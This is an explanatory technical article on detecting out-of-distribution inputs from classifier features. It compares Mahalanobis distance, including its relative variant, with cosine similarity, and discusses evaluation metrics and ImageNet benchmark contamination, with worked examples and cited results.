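# Cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

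## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from outside the distribution of a classifier's training data. An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will eventually receive a picture of something else, and by default it assigns that picture to one of the thousand. A detector is meant to flag such inputs. Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity are two standard ways to compare the network's internal description of a new input with the training data, and each gives a single number. Mahalanobis distance uses a statistical model fitted to the training data, while cosine similarity compares only the directions of feature vectors.

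### Why a classifier can be confident about the wrong thing

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities add up to one, and the largest serves as the network's confidence. None of the probability is set aside for the possibility that the input belongs to none of the classes. Because exponentials grow fast, larger logits can also produce much higher confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 67%, and multiplying all three by five raises it to 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

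*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence tends to 100% as almost any input is scaled up, under a very mild condition on the network's weights. The proof covers ReLU networks, a large family of networks that set negative values to zero between layers. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Once an input is scaled up far enough, it stays in one region, and the gaps between its logits grow in proportion to the scaling, as in the example with 2, 1 and 0.

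The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot be scaled up past a maximum. Measurements on images show a similar but weaker effect. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. Its average confidence was 80% on the house numbers, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10's test images.

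Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline detector because confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs, though less than it should. Detectors can often do better by using the network's features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared eleven detection methods on 26 ImageNet classifiers, and for 25 of them the best method used these features.

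### What a post-hoc detector does

Those earlier numbers form the feature vector, the list of values that the network computes for an input just before its final classification layer. In SwinV2-B, a common image network, the list has 1,024 entries. A post-hoc detector leaves the trained network unchanged. It extracts the feature vector, computes a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and flags the input if the score is below a threshold.

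These methods are attractive mostly because they don't require retraining the network. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that retraining can be prohibitively expensive in production. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, add that the strongest networks are often strong because they were pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, so changing the training is usually impractical.

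In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a new photograph of a dog is ID, since dog is one of the ten classes, and a photograph of a mountain is OOD. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, such as a photograph of an apple, which is still a small colour picture of a single object. Far-OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits, are plainly different from the training data.

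An image can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where its class is new, or covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the image looks different, like a blurred photograph of a dog. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, defined near-OOD data by semantic shift alone and far-OOD data by semantic shift plus an obvious change of domain. Most researchers want detectors to flag new classes but accept the blurred dog. Detectors often fail to do this. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) counted corrupted and restyled in-distribution images as familiar in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the results of most methods on near-OOD data fell by more than 10%.

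### Mean, covariance and norm

A score needs some summary of where the training features lie. Suppose a network produced only two features, and four training images of one class had the feature vectors (2, 1), (4, 3), (6, 3) and (8, 5). Averaging each feature separately gives the class mean, (5, 3). The variance of a feature is its average squared deviation from the mean, which comes to 5 for the first feature and 2 for the second. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations, here 3. It is positive because the images with a high first feature also tend to have a high second one. The covariance matrix puts these numbers together, with the variances on the diagonal:

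$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two new inputs, at (6.5, 4) and (6.5, 2), each lie at a Euclidean distance of about 1.8 from the class mean. The four training points run from lower left to upper right. The first input lies along that line, while the second lies off to the side, where the class has no examples. Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance of the training data to measure each deviation relative to the spread in that direction, so it places the second input farther from the mean.

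The feature norm is the length of the feature vector. The vector (4, 3) has norm 5, since 4² + 3² = 25. The vector (8, 6) points in the same direction and has norm 10. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it gives both vectors the same score, while Mahalanobis distance can distinguish them.

### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

Nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so the usual way to set the threshold uses ID data only. Compute the score on ID examples that played no part in training or fitting, sort the results, and put the threshold where 95% of them pass. The detector will then wrongly flag about one familiar input in twenty, which is the price agreed beforehand. Here is a made-up set of scores, with higher meaning more familiar:

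| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 95, 93, 92, 90, 89, 88, 86, 85, 84, 82, 80, 79, 77, 75, 72, 70, 66, 61, 55, 38 |
| 10 OOD | 81, 68, 57, 50, 46, 41, 33, 27, 20, 12 |

Accepting 19 of the 20 ID inputs (95%) puts the threshold at 55. The detector then also accepts three of the 10 OOD inputs, which score 81, 68 and 57. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at this threshold. Here it is 30%, and lower is better. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is 100% minus FPR95, or 70% here.

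AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The table contains 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one ID and one OOD input, and the ID input scores higher in 181 of them, so the AUROC is 90.5%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

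A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR95. If the second-lowest ID score were 40 instead of 55, the threshold would drop to 40, six OOD inputs would pass, and FPR95 would double to 60%, while AUROC would fall only to 89%. This is because FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID examples, while AUROC averages over all the examples. With confidence as the score, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85% on house numbers but an FPR95 of 78%.

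(A warning about conventions. FPR95 as defined here treats ID inputs as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, and taken literally that would turn FPR95 into the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.)

Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs raises about fifty false alarms for every OOD input it catches, even if its AUROC is high.

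Some detectors use OOD examples to fit part of their score as well as to test it. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear rule to the features of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, using OOD images as examples of what to reject. The average AUROC was 94.5% on new images from an OOD dataset included in the fit, but 74.7% on a dataset left out of it, which is worse than the 80.8% from a score that used no OOD data. The rule had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results in this way, so that common practice seems safe.

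### The ImageNet tests

Most large-scale comparisons start from a classifier for ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues' version of the OpenOOD collection uses 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set as ID test data and adds five OOD sets. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. For CIFAR-10, the OOD sets are grouped by the content of the pictures. That becomes ambiguous with a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are therefore the ones that were harder for detectors in 2023, which probably correlates with visual similarity but isn't a direct measure of it.

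Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", after finding that many images in the older test sets showed objects from ImageNet's own classes. In random samples of 400 images from each set, the share was 59.5% in Places, 41.6% in SSB-hard, 25.6% in Textures, 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in the iNaturalist plants. Some labels overlapped with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In other cases the label didn't name the object, so a picture filed under "striped" in Textures may well show a zebra.

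ID images in an OOD test set distort the results because the test counts correctly accepting them as an error. If 59.5% of an "OOD" set is really ID, a flawless detector that accepts 95% of ID images will show an FPR95 of about 57%. Contamination can also shrink or hide a better method's lead. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an image of a desert road with a pole beside it. A strong network recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and was marked down for its confidence, while a weaker network missed the pole and got credit. Removing the contaminated images from the Species set lowered the false positive rate of the Mahalanobis score by 33.2%, compared with 25.6% for the softmax baseline.

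For NINCO, the same team checked every image by eye, using a network's five best guesses as a reminder of the thousand classes, and removed any that were ambiguous. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes, some of which are very hard to detect. The best detector in the study accepted as in-distribution 84% of the doughnuts, which networks tend to mistake for bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which they mistake for sea lions. SSB-hard remains in OpenOOD's near-OOD group, so an average over that group warrants more caution than the NINCO figure alone.

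ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set, has 31,807 images in 637 classes, as described in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built the newest set, in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from ImageNet validation images that annotators could not assign to any of the thousand classes, keeping 655 that clearly show something else. These images went through the same collection process as the ID data, so a detector cannot rely on differences in style or source. No combination of classifier and detector brought FPR95 below 51%, and the strongest network in the comparison had an FPR95 3.8 times its value on NINCO.

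### Parametric and non-parametric methods

Statisticians call a model parametric when a fixed, finite set of numbers describes it, however much data there is. The Gaussian (or normal) distribution is the usual example. In two dimensions it has five parameters, two for the mean and three for the covariance matrix, and a million training examples only sharpen the estimates of those same five. A non-parametric model has no such ceiling, and its complexity can grow with the data. The k-nearest-neighbour score, the negative distance from an input to its k-th closest training feature, is of this kind: it keeps the training features themselves, and every new example adds detail. (The name is slightly misleading, since somebody still has to choose k.)

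The trade-off between assuming that data are Gaussian and not assuming it is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose someone has 100 measurements and wants to know the value that only one measurement in a thousand exceeds. If the data are Gaussian, that value is the mean plus about 3.1 standard deviations, and 100 measurements are enough to estimate both tolerably well. Without the assumption, the sample provides little guidance, because it probably contains nothing that extreme. But if large values are more common than a Gaussian allows, the Gaussian estimate will typically be too low, and collecting more data won't fix this because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

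Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and Müller and Hein found networks whose features badly violate this assumption. Cosine similarity fits no covariance and is usually called non-parametric, though that label needs some qualification. When a method's assumption about the features is wrong, its score ranks some OOD inputs above familiar ones, and the detector accepts them. The 95% acceptance rate for ID inputs is unaffected, because the threshold is set from the actual scores of held-out ID examples.

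## How the Mahalanobis score works and what it assumes

The Mahalanobis score is based on the Mahalanobis distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest class mean. Lee et al. (2018) introduced it as a detector for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and later work has mostly kept their formula for the basic score. They justified the score with a Gaussian model of the features, but that model explains less of the score's success than they expected.

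### Computing the score

Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of training image $i$, and $y_i$ its class. Fitting starts with the class means. For a class $c$ with $N_c$ training images, the mean is

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

The next step is to subtract from every training feature vector the mean of its own class, and to compute one covariance matrix from all $N$ differences together:

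$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

This matrix, the tied covariance, describes the spread of features around their class means but not the distances between the means. A separate matrix for each class could describe the spread more accurately, but with 1,024 features each matrix would have 524,800 distinct entries to estimate, and ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class.

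For a new input with feature vector $z$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

$$d_c^2(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

and the Mahalanobis score is the negative of the smallest of these distances, $-\min_c d_c^2(z)$. The minus sign makes familiar inputs score high.

The class in the earlier two-feature example had mean (5, 3), variances of 5 and 2, and a covariance of 3. The inverse of its covariance matrix is

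$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ -3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

so an input that deviates from the mean by $a$ in the first feature and $b$ in the second has a squared distance of $2a^2 - 6ab + 5b^2$. The two new inputs, at (6.5, 4) and (6.5, 2), deviate by (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1). They are equally far from the mean in Euclidean terms, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.5 and 18.5.

We can add a second class with the same spread around a mean of (10, 3). The input at (6.5, 4) has a squared distance of 50.5 from the new class, so the original class is still the nearest and the score is −0.5. The input at (6.5, 2) has a squared distance of 8.5 from the new class, so the new class is the nearest and the score is −8.5, even though its mean is about twice as far away as the original class's mean in Euclidean distance.

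Taking the minimum discards the distances to the other classes, which can be informative too. *MahaVar* (2026) builds a detector that also uses how much the distances vary across classes.

### Why Lee and colleagues expected Gaussian features

If the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logarithm of their density at $z$ is $-\tfrac12 d_c^2(z)$ plus a constant that depends on $\Sigma$. With a tied covariance, this constant is the same for every class, so the class with the smallest distance has the highest density, and the score ranks inputs by that density. If each class had its own covariance, the constants would differ, and the distance alone would not determine which class has the highest density.

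Nobody trains a classifier to have Gaussian features. The reason for expecting them came from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method that models each class as a Gaussian and then applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each class given the features. Write $\pi_c$ for the share of class $c$ in the data. With a tied covariance, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\pi_c\, e^{-d_c^2(z)/2}}{\sum_k \pi_k\, e^{-d_k^2(z)/2}}$$

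Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

$$-\tfrac12 d_c^2(z) = -\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ does not involve the class. It appears as the same factor in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top z + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top z + b_k}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c$$

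This is a softmax over linear functions of the features, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" class-wise Gaussian distributions.

A detector can gain from the Gaussian model because the Mahalanobis score keeps the term that cancels in the softmax probabilities. This term becomes very negative when $z$ is far from every class. Without it, the softmax probabilities only compare the classes with one another, so one class can have a high probability at a point where every class has almost no density.

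The inference from softmax back to Gaussian features doesn't hold, though. Take a single feature that is never negative, and two equally common classes with densities $e^{-z}$ and $2e^{-2z}$. Both are exponential distributions, heavily skewed and nothing like a Gaussian. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is $z - \log 2$, a linear function of $z$, so the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. More generally, suppose the density of each class is

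$$p(z \mid c) = h(z)\, e^{w_c^\top z - A_c}$$

where $A_c$ is whatever constant makes the density integrate to one. Bayes' rule then gives softmax probabilities for any choice of $h$, because $h$ cancels. Statisticians call such a set of distributions an exponential family, and Gaussians with a tied covariance are one case. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models and Clustering Using Deep Representation* (2018) accordingly interprets softmax training as assuming an exponential family, with no commitment to the Gaussian. Logistic regression, the two-class version of a softmax layer, avoids the Gaussian assumption altogether, as *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) notes.

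This matters for detection because $h$ strongly affects where features are common and where they are rare. Classification training rewards the network for correct class probabilities, which don't depend on $h$. The Gaussian model assumes a particular $h$ that the softmax layer doesn't require.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two outputs. The two classes formed clusters with visibly different covariances, so a tied covariance fits at least one of them badly. The researchers then tried a separate Gaussian for each class, as well as mixtures of several Gaussians. On a network trained on all ten digits, with pictures of clothing as OOD data, separate covariances raised the AUROC from 75.3% to 93.5% in the layer before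 the output but made almost no difference at the output (91.8%, against 92.1% with a tied covariance). Results on CIFAR-10 networks were mixed, and the tied covariance sometimes did better.

Lee and colleagues tested their assumption by assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers), this was about as accurate as the network's softmax layer. But classification accuracy depends only on whether the boundaries between classes are in the right place. For detection, the model must also be right about regions far from all the classes, and the skewed example above shows that good boundaries don't guarantee this.

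### Whitening and low-variance directions

The distance formula is easier to interpret in another set of coordinates. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which deviations are uncorrelated. The variance along eigenvector $u_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. With $D$ features, the squared distance becomes a sum over $D$ directions:

$$d_c^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\left(u_i^\top (z-\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

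Each term is the squared deviation in one direction divided by the variance in that direction, which is the deviation in standard deviations, squared. In the two-feature example, the eigenvalues are about 6.85 along the line of the training points and 0.146 across it, so a deviation across the line adds about 47 times as much to the squared distance as an equal deviation along it. The input at (6.5, 2) deviates from the original class mean by 0.75 along the line and 1.64 across it. These deviations add 0.08 and 18.4 to the squared distance, so more than 99% of it comes from the deviation across the line.

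Whitening changes the coordinates to include this weighting. One way is to rotate the axes to the eigenvectors and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The training features, measured from their class means, then have a variance of one in every direction and no correlations, and the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Eigenvectors are convenient axes, but others also work, as *AP-OOD* (2026) shows. In the example, the new coordinates could be $a-b$ and $a-2b$, since $(a-b)^2 + (a-2b)^2$ equals $2a^2-6ab+5b^2$.

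On average over the training data, each direction contributes exactly one to the squared distance between an input and its own class mean. This follows from how $\Sigma$ is computed and holds even if the features aren't Gaussian. A network with 512 features therefore has an average squared distance of 512 on its training images. A direction in which those images hardly vary contributes as much to this average as the direction that separates cats from dogs.

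This equal weighting can help or hurt OOD detection. It helps when the training images vary little along a direction but an unfamiliar image deviates noticeably along it, because dividing by the small variance turns even a slight deviation into strong evidence that the image is OOD. If unfamiliar images vary along that direction just as familiar ones do, the direction only adds noise to the score. Dividing by a very small variance also magnifies any error in estimating that variance.

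### What the 2018 results measured

Lee and colleagues reported excellent results, and the paper made the Mahalanobis score a standard method. Most of the performance came from two additions to the score, however. The authors separated the effects in one experiment, with a 34-layer ResNet (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as OOD data:

| Detector | OOD inputs detected at 95% ID acceptance | AUROC |
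|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis score alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With input perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With several layers combined | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both additions | 96.4% | 99.1% |

ODIN, the strongest earlier method, divides the logits by a constant before applying the softmax and also changes the input slightly. Lee and colleagues changed the input in a similar way. They moved each pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raised the Mahalanobis score, then scored the altered image. They also computed a Mahalanobis score at several depths of the network and took a weighted sum.

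The plain score beat softmax confidence by 22 points in this test but was 32 points behind ODIN. The 96.4% is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how well the distance performs by itself.

The comparison also depended on tuning with OOD data. The authors chose the perturbation size and layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. When they tuned with adversarial images instead, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier, the full system's detection rate fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and ODIN's fell from 86.6% to 40.3%. The plain score needs no tuning, so its rate stayed at 54.5%, which was higher than ODIN's in this fairer comparison.

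Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested how well the tuned system transfers to other OOD data. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, was 98.2% when they tuned it on LSUN images but 43.4%, worse than guessing, when they tuned it on house numbers. For a CIFAR-10 network the drop was smaller, from 99.7% to 86.1%. Lee and Kang's linear rule failed in much the same way.

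### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi thought the tied-covariance assumption implausible and wanted to know why the score worked anyway. They used the same setting, a 512-feature CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers as OOD data. They split the sum over directions into the nine directions with the most variance, which together account for about 70% of the total variance, and the remaining 503.

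The 503 narrow directions alone gave an AUROC of 94.1%, slightly better than the 93.9% from all 512. The nine wide ones gave 88.1%, a little worse than Euclidean distance (89.3%). In this test, the advantage of Mahalanobis over Euclidean distance came from the directions in which familiar images vary least.

Those directions contribute almost nothing to classification. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a simple classifier on the nine widest directions, it was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. For this test they ranked directions by the total variance of the features, without first subtracting class means, so the directions are not quite the same as those in the detection test.

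A further experiment fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and used the distance from the overall mean as the score. This score had an AUROC of 93.9%, matching the original. The AUROC was still 93.9% when the score used only the same 503 directions that were nearly useless for classification.

These results are hard to reconcile with the classification-based justification. If the score worked because it reproduces the classifier's probabilities, removing the class labels and the directions the classifier relies on should have made detection much worse, yet it made no difference. Gaussian discriminant analysis may still describe the class boundaries well, but it doesn't explain how the detector recognises house numbers. More likely, house numbers change features that stay nearly constant across CIFAR-10 images.

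If that is right, the Mahalanobis score and softmax-based detectors rely on different information, so combining them should help, and it often did. With detectors tuned on house numbers, adding ODIN to the class-free score raised AUROC on LSUN from 88.1% to 96.9% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, but lowered it from 76.7% to 56.4% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

House numbers are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, and a result from one kind of shift on one network isn't enough to show where the signal usually lies. *MaRS* (2026) found a similar pattern in pathology images, using residuals computed from a network's features rather than the features themselves. More than 90% of the variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions, and OOD images stood out mainly in the others. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) ran a broader test on modern ImageNet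 networks, keeping only the widest or only the narrowest directions. Some networks came close to their best result with a few wide directions, while others needed most of the directions. For one network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the best results came mainly from the narrow directions. Where the signal lies therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the shift.

### The relative Mahalanobis score

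The narrow directions can make detection worse on near-OOD data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, which has different classes, as OOD data. The plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for the largest softmax probability. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports the same weakness on OpenOOD's near-OOD tests with a different network.

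Ren and colleagues found that in the 120 directions with the most variance, OOD images were farther from the class means than ID images. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar average distances, so those directions mostly added noise. This is the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found with house numbers. Using only the 76 directions with the most variance raised the AUROC to 79.7%, but choosing the best number required OOD data. The class-free score, which had matched the original on house numbers, had an AUROC of 52.9%, barely better than guessing. A plausible explanation is that CIFAR-10 photographs are too similar to CIFAR-100 photographs to change the nearly constant features, so the useful differences are in the directions where the classes differ.

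A simulation by the same authors shows how the noise accumulates. The data had 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two familiar classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first feature and zero in all the others. OOD points were centred at −3 and +3 in the first feature and were otherwise identical. The first feature alone separates the groups, since OOD points lie about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to their squared distance. But the other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation partly hides the gap of 64, and the AUROC was only 83.1%.

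Their remedy was to estimate how much of the distance has nothing to do with class, and subtract it. They fitted one background Gaussian to all the training features together, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, just as in the class-free score. The distance to the background and the relative distance are

$$d_0^2(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0), \qquad r_c(z) = d_c^2(z) - d_0^2(z)$$

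and the relative Mahalanobis score is $-\min_c r_c(z)$. The background distance is the same for every class, so the nearest class never changes. The relative score is simply the plain score plus $d_0^2(z)$.

The subtraction works because the total covariance $\Sigma_0$ equals the tied covariance $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means. In a direction where all the classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians match, so that direction's contributions to the two distances roughly cancel. In a direction where the class means are far apart, $\Sigma_0$ is much larger than $\Sigma$, so the background distance is small and subtracting it leaves most of the class distance. In the simulation, the 1,023 uninformative features contributed almost nothing to the relative distance. The first feature contributed about 56 for OOD points and about zero for familiar ones, and the AUROC was 100%.

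The relative score also has a reading in terms of probability. Let $p_c$ be the Gaussian density of class $c$ and $p_0$ the background density. Since the logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared distance plus a constant,

$$\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac12\, r_c(z) + \tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}$$

The last term is the same for every input and class, so ranking inputs by the relative score is equivalent to ranking them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio measures how much more likely the input is under the best-fitting class than under a model of the training data as a whole. An image that is equally unusual under both models gets no penalty. The method does not require Gaussians. When Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with normalising flows, a more flexible kind of density model, subtracting the background still raised the AUROC from 76.1% to 78.3%.

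They tested the relative score on images, text and DNA. The text task used CLINC, a collection of user requests labelled by intent, with requests outside the known intents as OOD data. The genomics task used DNA fragments of 250 letters, with ten classes of bacteria as ID and 60 others as OOD. In the selected AUROC figures below, ViT is an image network and BERT is a text network, which they also trained on DNA for the genomics task. "Pretrained" means that the features come from general training, with no further training on the ID classes.

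| ID and OOD data | Network | Plain | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| CLINC intents | BERT, pretrained | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| CLINC intents | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
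| Genomics | Convolutional network, from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Genomics | BERT, pretrained | 48.5% | 60.4% | – |
| Genomics | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

On genomics, the relative score improved on the plain Mahalanobis score by more than 15 points, but the plain score was close to guessing. The relative score beat softmax confidence by 2.5 points for the network trained from scratch and matched it for the fine-tuned one. Much of the subtraction's benefit on this task therefore came from correcting a failure specific to the Mahalanobis score.

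On CIFAR-100 and CLINC, fine-tuning on the ID classes removed the relative score's advantage, and the plain score performed slightly better. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning suppresses features unrelated to the classes, which would leave little for the background term to remove. On genomics, the relative score kept its advantage, and the plain score was unstable during training. For the convolutional network, the plain score's AUROC reached 66.2% early on and then fell to 53.1%, while classification accuracy kept improving. The relative score rose along with accuracy and levelled off. For the fine-tuned BERT model, the plain score's early peak of 77.5% was higher than the relative score's final 72.0%, but knowing to stop training at that peak would require OOD data.

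Newer ImageNet results fit the same pattern. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative score helped most on networks pretrained at large scale but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across twelve networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the plain and relative scores had the same average FPR95, 37.2%, but which score did better varied by network. The relative score had the lower FPR95 on one version of DeiT3 (40.8% against 43.3%), while the plain score had the lower FPR95 on a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet (35.7% against 37.6%).

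Subtracting the background should make far-OOD data harder to detect. Kamoi and Kobayashi's class-free score, which detected house numbers as well as the original did, is $-d_0^2$, and the relative score adds $d_0^2$ back. An input that looks unlike the training data of every class therefore loses part of the penalty that would have flagged it.

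## How the cosine score works and what it ignores

The cosine score measures how closely a feature vector points in the direction of a class mean. It requires only the class means from the training data and ignores the norm of the feature vector and the covariance of the training features. Ignoring them can help or hurt detection.

### Computing the score

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine score is the largest such value over all classes:

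$$s(z) = \max_c \cos(z,\mu_c) = \max_c \frac{z^\top \mu_c}{\|z\|\,\|\mu_c\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The earlier two-feature example had class means at (5, 3) and (10, 3). For the input at (6.5, 4) and the first mean, the dot product is 6.5 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 44.5. The lengths are 7.632 and 5.831, so the cosine is 0.99994. The cosine with the second mean is 0.966, so the score is the larger value, 0.99994.

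The input at (6.5, 2) has a cosine of 0.971 with the first mean and 0.99998 with the second, so it gets a higher cosine score than the first input. The Mahalanobis score ranks them in the opposite order, with −0.5 for the first input and −8.5 for the second. The second input points in almost exactly the same direction as (10, 3) but is only about 65% as long, and length doesn't affect the cosine score.

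### Class means, weight vectors and training features

Some detectors compare the input with the classifier's own weight vectors instead of the class means. The logit of class $c$ is

$$w_c^\top z + b_c = \|w_c\|\,\|z\|\cos(w_c, z) + b_c$$

so keeping only the cosine removes both norms and the bias. A detector can also store every training feature and use the cosine with the closest ones, which amounts to a kNN score on features of length one. In this section, "cosine score" means the class-mean form unless stated otherwise.

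Papers sometimes use the same name for different forms of the cosine score. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposed the class-mean form as Class Typical Matching (CTM). A later benchmark, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), also includes a score called CTM, but that score uses weight vectors, so the benchmark's results for it are not direct evidence about class means.

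The difference can be large. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier subtracted the overall mean from the class means, then measured how well the weight vectors line up with them. Converted to cosines, their figures are 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13, an older type of image network that they trained from scratch on four datasets, and 0.37 to 0.57 for ViTs fine-tuned on the same datasets. The two forms therefore use nearly the same directions on VGG-13, provided the features are centred too, and quite different ones on the ViTs.

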